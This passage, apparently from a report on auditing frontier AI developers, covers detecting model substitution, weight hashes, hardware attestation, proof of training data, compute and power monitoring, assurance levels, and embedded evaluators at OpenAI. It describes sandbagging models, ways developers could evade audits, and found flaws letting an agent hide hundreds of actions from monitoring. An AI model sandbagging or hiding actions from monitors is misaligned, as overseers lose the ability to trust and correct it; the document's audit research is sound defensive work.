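Suppose that 1% of a service's answers come from another model, and that the auditor could recognise every one of them. The chance that 300 random queries all miss is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the auditor would catch at least one with a probability of about 95%. Zhang, Zhang and Qin give the general formula:

queries needed = ln(1/*δ*) / (*ε* · *q*),

where *δ* is the acceptable risk of missing the substitution, *ε* is the share of answers from the other model, and *q* is the chance that such an answer is recognisable. With *δ* = 5%, *ε* = 1% and *q* = 1, the formula gives 300.

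In practice, most answers from a substitute model look ordinary. If only one in ten is recognisable, 300 queries have about a 26% chance of detecting the substitution, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000.

The audited model can also give answers that look like another model's. If 1% of its answers do, 300 queries to an honest service will turn up at least one about 95% of the time, so one suspicious answer is little evidence of a substitution. If a single suspicious answer is to raise the alarm, keeping false alarms at 5% over 300 queries requires that no more than about one honest answer in 6,000 look suspicious. Few tests can meet that standard, so the auditor usually has to count suspicious answers and decide whether there are too many. In the example, an honest service would produce about three in 300 queries and a dishonest one about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.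 Telling the two apart with 5% false alarms and 95% detection takes about 1,600 queries, even if every answer from the substitute is recognisable.

Halving the share of requests answered by a substitute model doubles the number of queries needed to detect it if honest services rarely give suspicious answers, and roughly quadruples the number if they often do. Zhang, Zhang and Qin found that many pairs of commercial models were close to the easier case, in which the number doubles. In a test of how well IRIS ranked honest and dishonest services, it needed about 8 queries at a share of 40% and about 64 at 5%. *API-TAIL* also tested shares as low as 5%, where the detection rate with 200 requests ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on the substitute.

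### Recording a hash of the weights

An auditor with access to the developer's files can check without statistics whether the weights file has changed. The auditor computes a hash of the file it tests during the audit, then months later computes a hash of the file that the developer says is in service. If the hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes. Publishing the hash in a public log would stop the developer from giving different auditors different hashes.

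The hashes have to cover everything the finding depends on. An auditor who hashed only the weights would miss a new system prompt or a removed filter, so the record should also include hashes of the system prompt, filters and routing rules. A hash can also change for legitimate reasons, such as when a developer rounds the weights or rearranges them for new chips. The auditor would then need to test the new version or watch the conversion.

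A matching hash shows that the company still has the audited file, but not that it is using that file to serve customers. The evidence for that may be the developer's word, a record kept by the loading software, or the account of an auditor who watched engineers start the server. A developer that wished to deceive could falsify the record, and an auditor who watched one server start doesn't know what the other servers are running or whether the model was replaced the next day.

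Cryptography offers a stronger link because the service can prove that a particular answer came from the committed weights without revealing them. According to Chauvin and colleagues, generating such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes several minutes, which is far too long for a chatbot. They also describe TOPLOC, a method that takes less computation, but it too needs the provider's cooperation.

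### Attestation by the hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read or alter, even if the machine's owner instructs it to. It can also report what it is running to outsiders. Cai and colleagues built a language-model service that runs in such an environment, combining a protected virtual machine on the main processor with NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode on the graphics chip (GPU). The service works in three steps.

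1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, the system hashes the core of the operating system and its start-up files. A start-up program checks the disk that holds the model-serving software, which in turn checks the hash of the weights as it loads them.
2. **Signing.** The processor signs a report of the start-up measurements with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The serving software also creates its own key, which identifies the protected program to users.
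3. **Verification.** The auditor checks the signature, compares the measurements with the ones recorded at the audit, and sends queries over a connection that only the holder of the program's key can read. Another machine therefore can't answer in its place.

Someone also has to read the serving software, because a program could load the audited weights, report the correct hash and forward difficult questions to a different model, and the signature would still be valid. Cai and colleagues therefore require the software to be open source, but the weights can stay private. A private model's name stands for a fixed hash, and users can check that the hash never changes. The system prompt and filters are verified only if they are part of the measured software.

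The slowdown is usually modest. With Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 chip, Cai and colleagues' service lost 15% of its throughput when handling one request at a time but only 3% with 64 at once. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4% to 8% on the same type of chip, which shrank as the batches and inputs grew. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of about 1% to 3% in a well-configured system and 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai.

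Larger models may need more spare capacity in protected mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) compared two model sizes and reports that the larger one could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in protected mode than in ordinary mode. *EnclaveX* (2026), a prototype that served Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, added no measurable overhead beyond that of protected mode. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a design for ordinary GPUs in which a protected processor checks the GPU's results before using them.

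These benchmarks and prototypes show that attested service is practical on current chips, at least for small models, but none is a trial in which a frontier developer attested to a model that an auditor had tested. Cai and colleagues regard adoption by providers as the main obstacle.

Security researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in trusted execution environments, including some that let a person with physical access to the machine extract secrets from it. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with updates, so a verifier also has to check that the machine is up to date. Companies mostly use the technology to protect a customer's data from the cloud provider that owns the machine. In an audit, the developer under suspicion may own the machine or be able to get physical access to it, which makes physical attacks harder to rule out.

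### Customers and staff that a sample never reaches

The calculation with 300 queries assumes that every query has the same 1% chance of reaching the other model. If the developer instead serves the other model only to a few selected customers, who account for 1% of all traffic, the auditor's account has no chance of reaching it, and three million queries would be no more likely to detect it than 300. A developer could also learn to recognise an auditor's queries and send only those to the audited model. Chauvin and colleagues consider this possible but risky for a provider, because it could create inconsistencies elsewhere that would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

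Selected customers could run the tests from their own accounts if the auditor knew who they were and they agreed to help. That would not work for a version used only by the company's staff, because outsiders cannot query it. Hashes don't solve the problem either, since the audited file can remain unchanged on one server while another server runs a different model.

An attestation covers only the machine that provides it. To rule out a second version of the model running elsewhere, the auditor would need attestations from every machine able to run the model, and a list of those machines that doesn't rely on the developer's own summary. Brundage and colleagues include internal use in the scope of an audit and want auditors to see how the company allocates its computing power. Those records could reveal a large group of chips not used for any declared model.

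## Checking how a model was trained and whether it was trained further

A hash can show that a weights file is the one the auditor tested, but not what data it was trained on or whether the developer has since trained another version from it. The auditor can't determine the data from the finished weights either, because different data can lead to the same weights, as Thudi and colleagues showed. The auditor therefore needs a record of the training that the developer declares and a way to detect any undeclared training.

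### What a training record contains

The record has to let someone else repeat the training, so it would need at least the following:

- the data, in the order in which the model saw it
- the training code and settings, such as the model's design and the step size
- the random seeds, which determine the starting weights and how the program shuffles the data
- checkpoints saved at regular intervals, with the state of the optimizer (the running averages that the training program carries from one step to the next)
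- hardware logs of which chips worked on the run, when, and for how long.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust over training data, describes an earlier scheme called proof of learning. For each checkpoint, the developer hands over the weights, a list of the data that produced them, and auxiliary information such as the optimizer's state.

A developer that compiles the record only after an auditor asks for it can leave out anything. To prevent this, the developer would hash each document and checkpoint as soon as it exists and send the hash to the auditor or a public log, so that it couldn't swap the item later. But a developer can also hash a false log, so the auditor still has to check that the declared data produced the weights.

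### Rerunning part of the training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes such a check, called proof of training data, which has four steps.

1. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes to a random number, and hashes the result. This last hash is the seed for the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would produce an unrelated order.
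2. The developer trains the model and gives the auditor the data, settings and checkpoints. The stretch of training between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. The auditor runs cheap tests on every segment, then picks some segments to rerun, both at random and because the tests looked odd.
4. For each chosen segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint at its start, trains it on the declared data, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

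The two results won't match exactly, because chips introduce small rounding differences. The auditor therefore measures the distance between them relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = distance(*A*, *D*) ÷ average of distance(*A*, *S*) and distance(*D*, *S*),

where *S* is the starting checkpoint, *D* is the developer's next checkpoint and *A* is the auditor's version of it. If *A* and *D* are each 10 units from *S* and 1 unit from each other, the error is 10%. Honest reruns of the same segment show how large an error to tolerate.

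Rerunning randomly chosen segments works well against widespread cheating. If half of 1,000 segments contain undeclared data, five random reruns will include at least one of those segments about 97% of the time. If only one segment contains undeclared data, five reruns have a 0.5% chance of including it, and even 100 reruns have only a 10% chance. The auditor therefore depends on the tests that take little compute to identify which segment to rerun.

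One of these tests uses the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just read. The auditor takes a sample of the declared text and calculates

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the sampled text.

In honest training, this number is usually highest at the checkpoint right after the model saw the text, and then falls. Another test looks for segments of training in which the weights changed by an unusually large amount. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests, when sampling 1% of the data, use 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting reruns.

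They tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained in 18 segments on about 8.8 billion tokens. In one experiment, they secretly added computer code to a single segment, increasing its data by 5%, or roughly 25 million tokens judging by the segment's size. The memorisation test missed the addition because an auditor can't test for text that nobody has declared. But the weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, and a rerun confirmed that the declared data didn't explain the change.

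The memorisation test is more useful when a developer claims to have used data it left out, such as examples meant to make the model safer. The test distinguished honestly reported segments from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

### Objections to proof of learning

Critics of proof of learning showed that a dishonest developer could produce a plausible record of training that never took place. The developer could choose the starting weights or the data to suit a model it already had, or join the records of two different runs to hide what happened before the join.

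Choi and colleagues reply that their scheme makes the developer settle the training data before it knows the starting weights or the order of the data. They argue that this also rules out published methods of forging a record to support a false claim about the training data. A join between two runs tends to show up as a sudden jump in the weights, and the model after the join has not memorized text from before it.

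They also set a stricter standard than proof of learning, which was meant to settle who owns a model and so only had to stop cheats who use less computing power than honest training would take. A developer hiding dangerous training data might be willing to use more.

Choi and colleagues don't claim that their scheme is provably secure. They say it would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, as well as small direct edits to the weights. Memorisation also seems weaker near the end of training, when the steps are smaller. The scheme doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model generates its own training data, so nobody can hash it in advance. This is a serious gap for frontier models, which get much of their later training that way.

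The auditor also has to see the developer's data, code and weights, and needs hardware that can repeat a segment of the training. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

### Making reruns match exactly

A tolerance may let a dishonest developer make a small undeclared change without being detected. Later work has tried to remove the rounding differences that make a tolerance necessary. These differences arise because computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

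*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the developer trains at higher precision than necessary, rounds the intermediate results, and shares some of its rounding decisions with the auditor. The method reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA chip, for models with up to 117 million weights, and worked for both full training and fine-tuning. *Verde* (2025) describes software that fixes the order of operations so that different chips give identical results.

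With exact reruns, the auditor can compare hashes instead of distances, and any mismatch is evidence of an error or a false record. The auditor still has to choose which segments to rerun.

### Proving the training without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer show that it carried out a training step correctly on committed data and weights, without revealing either. The auditor needs no copy of the data and no matching hardware, and a false proof has only a negligible chance of passing. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof reveals the training procedure, because it has to specify which computation took place.

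To produce the proof, the developer expresses the whole training step as equations and commits to every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the resources such proofs require. The largest model for which it lists a proof of a training step has 13 billion weights, and that proof covers only LoRA fine-tuning, in which most of the weights stay fixed.

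In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced that proof on a single NVIDIA A100 chip. Proving one step on one training example took up to 249 seconds, plus 554 seconds to generate the commitments. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. According to Xia and colleagues, whose team includes one of the zkLoRA researchers, proving such a step takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it.

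In Xia and colleagues' own test on a 13-billion-weight model, proving one step on 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens would take about 146,000 such steps, and proving them all would take about 550 days on one chip, although several chips could share the work. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs of 17 to 31 seconds per step, also for LoRA.

Proofs that cover the training of every weight exist only for much smaller networks. *zkDL* (2023) reports proofs that take less than a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) list another system that needs 882 seconds per step for an image classifier of about the same size. They consider it impractical to prove every step for a large language model with current techniques. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) explain that this is difficult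 because the work grows with the number of steps.

Liang and colleagues therefore prove a model's test score rather than anything about its training. In their protocol, the developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what the committed model scored. For a 13-billion-weight model, they estimate that proving the parts of the computation they covered would take 131 seconds. The protocol would stop a developer from tailoring the model to the questions or misreporting the score. But it wouldn't rule out that a low virology score came from weak elicitation or sandbagging.

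Even a complete proof of training covers only the run it describes. A developer could prove that it trained the released model on clean data, then fine-tune a copy on virology the next day, and the proof would remain valid.

### Accounting for computing power

To look for undeclared runs, the auditor can start with the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines compute accounting as measuring how much computing power a developer used and checking that its declared work explains nearly all of it. In its simplest form,

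unexplained use = (chips × hours × operations per hour) − (operations in declared and verified work).

An auditor can check for a large undeclared training run by estimating how much computation a developer's chips could have done while they were working, then subtracting the computation used for declared tasks. If the remainder is too small for a large training run, no such run took place on those chips. The auditor needs purchase and rental records to establish which chips the developer has, logs of when they were working, and a list of training runs and other uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests verifying the declared uses by rerunning parts of them and by using measurements to work out what kind of task a chip is doing.

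Estimates of the computing power used in training are inexact because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run that the developer describes as 10^25 operations but that may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. If an auditor accepts repetition as the explanation without checking it, the developer could have used the extra 5 × 10^24 operations for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes one option, which is to assume that declared work ran efficiently. A developer that wasted computing power would then have to explain the extra use.

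### Measuring electricity instead of trusting logs

Logs come from machines that the developer controls, but sensors outside the chips could provide a separate check. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a small language model. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work (answering requests and idling). The detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden among the requests, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

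The detector depends on clean recordings of the permitted work. If these recordings include some training, the detector can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson suggests running a known training task to check whether the detector flags it, but this reveals only some of the failures.

A meter for a whole site would be easier to install. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use this pattern to detect training. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also detected at least 87% of runs over a day when they used the best disguise the researchers found. In small-scale tests, that disguise required 93%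 to 267% more computing power to reach the same result. The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre.

Both methods detect training where the operator has declared none. Frontier developers train models all the time, so the methods would help mainly at sites that a developer says it uses only to serve customers.

### Proposals for regulators and treaties

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses hardware checks for both national regulation and treaties. In one proposal, the developer regularly logs its weights and data positions, and inspectors compare logs from a sample of chips with the training record. The review also cites a recommendation from RAND, a research organisation, to combine checks on computing power with "know your customer" rules. Such rules could require cloud companies to identify who rents their chips, which would help a regulator because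 a developer may also use chips it doesn't own. A stricter proposal would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before it could start, but no prototype exists.

When states are rivals, inspectors can't assume that the operator's logs or staff are trustworthy. Kimpson and colleagues favour external meters because the alternatives (logs kept by the chips, taps on the network between them, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews) all rely on the operator's hardware or people. Attested hardware could sign the logs, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, more research is needed before attestation could resist a state with physical access to the chips.

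Most of these proposals are about finding large training runs, because the agreements under discussion targeted those. A developer needs much less training to restore one dangerous capability.

### How small a dangerous run can be

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out and apply the correction. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 300 million tokens therefore takes

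6 × 70 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 operations.

A modern chip running at an assumed 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need roughly 90 hours for the fine-tuning. In practice, one chip doesn't have enough memory for ordinary fine-tuning of a model this large, but eight chips, each running at the same rate, would take about 11 hours. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes 50,000 times as many operations.

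O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens when they tried to teach biology to models that had never seen it. Far less training may be enough if the capability is only hidden. Taylor and colleagues unlocked their sandbagging models by training them repeatedly on one correct answer. The table compares these cases with running a cluster of 10,000 such chips for a month, or 7.2 million chip-hours.

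| Activity, for a model with 70 billion weights | Chip-hours | Share of the cluster's month |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million | 61% |
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | 88 | 0.001% |
| 100 passes over one 1,000-token answer | 0.03 | 0.0000004% |
| Copying the weights file | 0 | 0% |

Suppose the auditor can account for 99% of the cluster's work. The remaining 1% is 72,000 chip-hours, which is less than 2% of what the full training run needs, so the auditor can rule out a full training run on this cluster. But 72,000 chip-hours is enough for more than 800 of the fine-tuning runs. To rule out even one of them, the auditor would have to account for 99.999% of the work, and ordinary faults and idle time would cause larger gaps than the 0.001% that this leaves.

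Kimpson's probe detected hidden training that lasted only about five seconds. In principle, sensors could find a small run that accounting would miss, but the developer would have to accept a sensor on every chip. The run would also have to take place on a chip that isn't supposed to be training anything, because one more short fine-tuning run would look normal on a chip that researchers use for experiments.

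A small run is much easier to check if the developer declares it. The auditor could repeat the entire fine-tuning run, using about 90 chip-hours, and compare the final weights instead of sampling segments. The auditor could then retest the updated model for virology. Requiring a record for every update would take little computing to enforce on honest developers, but it would do little to expose a developer that keeps an update secret.

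### The undisclosed copy

A copied file is even harder to find, because neither copying a model nor using the copy involves any training for a sensor to detect. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Using the copy takes little computing power. Generating text requires about two operations per weight for each token, so at the rate assumed above, one chip could produce up to 10 million tokens an hour. Real systems are usually less efficient, but a few employees using an old checkpoint would still go unnoticed among the company's other traffic.

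An auditor can start with the training record, which includes the hash of every declared checkpoint. If the developer used unlearning to remove the model's knowledge of virology, the record must list the checkpoint from just before the unlearning, which still had that knowledge. The auditor can ask where that file is now and who can open it. If the developer says it deleted the file, the auditor can check the places where it was stored, but no test can show that nobody kept another copy.

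If the developer filtered its data instead, no checkpoint from that run should contain much knowledge of virology, and the auditor can use the record to check the filtering. But the developer may also have models trained separately on unfiltered data, which the record of that run would not show. The auditor would have to search the company's storage and talk to its staff to find them.

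## What auditors inside a company can and cannot establish

Auditors need to be inside a company to search its storage or question its staff. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to do this routinely, with deep, secure access to non-public information. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models and could get more work if the proposal were adopted. Still, they openly acknowledge that the cheaper kinds of audit can detect little.

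### The four assurance levels

At each higher AI Assurance Level (AAL), the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues borrow the distinction between unintentional error and fraud from financial auditing. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find errors but are less likely to find fraud. The costs below are loose estimates. The dates are forecasts made in January 2026, and those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon.

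| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, and the company's written statements | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, computing records, staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
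| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights, training data and relevant records, and any relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit of the virology claim would look much like an ordinary capability test. The auditor queries the model with its filters on and off, briefly tries to get past the safeguards, reads what the company provides and interviews a few key people. This can reveal virology knowledge that standard tests bring out, safeguards that plainly fail, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but not capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed models or training runs, or any intentional concealment. The auditor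 largely accepts the company's account of how it deleted the virology without checking it. A model that sandbags as well as Cedar, which a team with full access to its weights judged honest, would very probably pass. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that so light a review wouldn't qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's own tests, removes the safeguards, examines some of the model's internals for signs of sandbagging, and uses statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the one in service. It also compares decision records and interviews with the written policy. Such an audit could find that the company ran several virology tests and published only the lowest score. It would still miss long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud, and models or training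 runs that the company kept off its lists. The auditor might also have no right to test the deletion by retraining the model, because Brundage and colleagues reserve white-box access for AAL-3.

AAL-3 gives the auditor access to all of the company's activities for several years. The auditor could retrain the model, read the training data, follow internal messages about safety and review major training runs as they happen. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the accounting for computing power is good enough. For example, they say an AAL-3 auditor could find that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed threshold. But restoring a model's virology capabilities by fine-tuning might take only about 90 chip-hours, and it is hard to imagine a workable threshold that low. These findings also depend on the monitoring working as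 intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Someone convinced that the company would use every opportunity to deceive still wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

At AAL-4, several independently selected teams would inspect buildings at short notice, check hardware attestations and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn a bounty for reporting theft or unaccounted-for computing power. The aim is to detect even fairly small hidden training runs, secret use of models without safeguards, and selective disclosure. Brundage and colleagues concede that an evasion technique nobody has thought of, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography, could still defeat these checks. The monitors also couldn't detect a copied checkpoint that nobody uses, so the auditor would need an employee to report it. Brundage and colleagues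 compare this level to verifying arms control treaties and think governments would probably have to take part.

### Right about the model, wrong about the company

An auditor can be right about everything they examine and still give people a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

- Portfolio blindness. A developer has many checkpoints, research models, previews for partners and versions fine-tuned for single customers. An auditor who examines only the most visible or best-behaved of them may correctly find no virology there and learn nothing about the rest.
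- Configuration drift. The company changes the software around the model after the audit, and the finding no longer describes the product.
- Safe parts in an unsafe assembly. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a single chat may still do harm inside a program that chains many steps and tools together. The reverse also happens, since strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe.
- Mismatched security. The public product is well protected, but the stored weights are not. A thief who took the checkpoint from just before the unlearning would have the virology and none of the safeguards. At least two frontier companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

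All four can happen without any dishonesty, and Brundage and colleagues say that auditors often drift towards whatever is easiest to examine. Portfolio blindness would be the most useful to a company that wanted to deceive, because the company would only have to choose which model to offer, and everything the auditor then reported about that model could be true.

They propose auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and governance as well as its models. If the company can't account for some of its computing power, it may not fully understand its own activities, or it may be misleading the auditor. Governance records help the auditor decide how far to trust other documents. For example, a memo confirming that a model's virology capabilities have been removed is more credible if its author had no release deadline to meet.

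### Tests before release and a first look at whole companies

According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, AI companies until recently called in outside reviewers only after training, shortly before a model's release. OpenAI had outside reviewers test GPT-5 at this stage, including on offensive hacking and on whether the model could plan laboratory work.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. OpenAI gave it API access to the finished model, a version that METR calls "railfree" (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw written reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its write-up before publication. The access was roughly AAL-1. Even so, tests like these are more relevant to the virology claim than most of the work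 outsiders have since done inside the companies, because they measure what a model can do.

METR had already tried looking at whole companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, then published a joint report after the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. Asking for the best internal model directly addresses portfolio blindness, but this relies on the company answering honestly, since a company with something to hide could hand over its second-best model.

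### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 brought outside investigators into OpenAI's offices, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site and that OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

Three people couldn't read all the material in that time. They acknowledged that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment and reliability they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details. One reader of the published report objected to calling it independent, because OpenAI had been able to redact it.

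The investigators at least knew what had happened and roughly when. An auditor looking for a covert change would have just as many records to search but no incident to start from, and would have more reason to worry about what the AI agents had missed.

### The monitoring pilot

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its own AI agents, sending one researcher each. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

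They found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents, which write software, bypass security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. This is a substantial result for two people in three weeks, and it is hard to see how anyone could have found these vulnerabilities by querying a model from outside.

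The public learned much less than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its safeguards in production, but they had not verified this. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The researchers said the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. They expect future evaluations to be more open.

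The pilot is relevant to how far an auditor can trust a company's logs, although it had nothing to do with what OpenAI's models know. If an agent can keep hundreds of actions out of the monitoring system, a clean log is weak evidence that nothing happened.

### The four agreements of November

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors", outside evaluators who work on a company's premises or in its systems for a period. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and by ITPro in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and on Mother Jones' account of the terms.

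| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what OpenAI's own tests missed | Checkpoints from that run, samples of the model's work in training and testing, monitoring records |
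| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Training runs, in order to monitor and debug them | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls, that models do not do so even in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may examine only agreed models and periods, and that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information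 merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from interviews with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

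Suppose an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that a colleague had fine-tuned virology knowledge back into a model. Under these terms, Apollo could not publish this as a finding until records or tests confirmed it. OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with evidence of concealment would therefore have to give it with the company's knowledge.

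METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. It sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments, but only for the one training run. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second METR assessment of its monitoring. Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, but it will also publish some of what it learns.

### Anthropic

The idea of embedding evaluators came from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, it pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with his own promise on 12 September. In November, though, TecnoAndroid described OpenAI as apparently the first company to put the idea into practice.

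Before the pledge, Anthropic had given an outside organization, METR, access on narrower terms. METR tried to get past Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and reported the exercise in March (METR, 2026). A 26-page report on the exercise went to Anthropic, and only some of METR's staff received even a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May.

In November METR published another assessment of Anthropic, which covered the company's use of AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR reports that the assessment alarmed people in the field because it suggested that leading companies might be close to having AI build more powerful AI with little human help. It is a useful precedent for capability audits, because a report by outsiders on a company's internal work changed what people believed its models could do.

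### Could any of these assessors find a covert change?

None of the four assessors at OpenAI is assigned to check that a dangerous capability is absent. OpenAI says this first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. An assessor could still find a hidden capability while looking for something else.

Apollo seems the best placed to do so. If a developer had trained a model to fail virology tests, the training data would contain questions paired with deliberately wrong answers, and Apollo will see some training data and the records of interventions in training. According to TecnoAndroid, John Steidley of Palisade Research argued that only this sort of access can show whether a developer trained a model to score well on a different test, which measures whether the model resists being shut down. But Apollo receives only data relevant to subversion, so it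 might never see the virology data.

METR can run elicitation experiments on checkpoints from the largest reinforcement learning run. If that run had strengthened a skill that OpenAI said the model lacked, METR might notice. It would not see a small fine-tuning run done later on another copy of the model.

Goodfire will study the models' internals, which is where the UK auditing game's blue team found its best early evidence of sandbagging. A Goodfire researcher might see signs of suppressed knowledge, but OpenAI would hear about them first. Transluce is reviewing tests of how models behave, so it could find that a test is weak without learning anything about virology.

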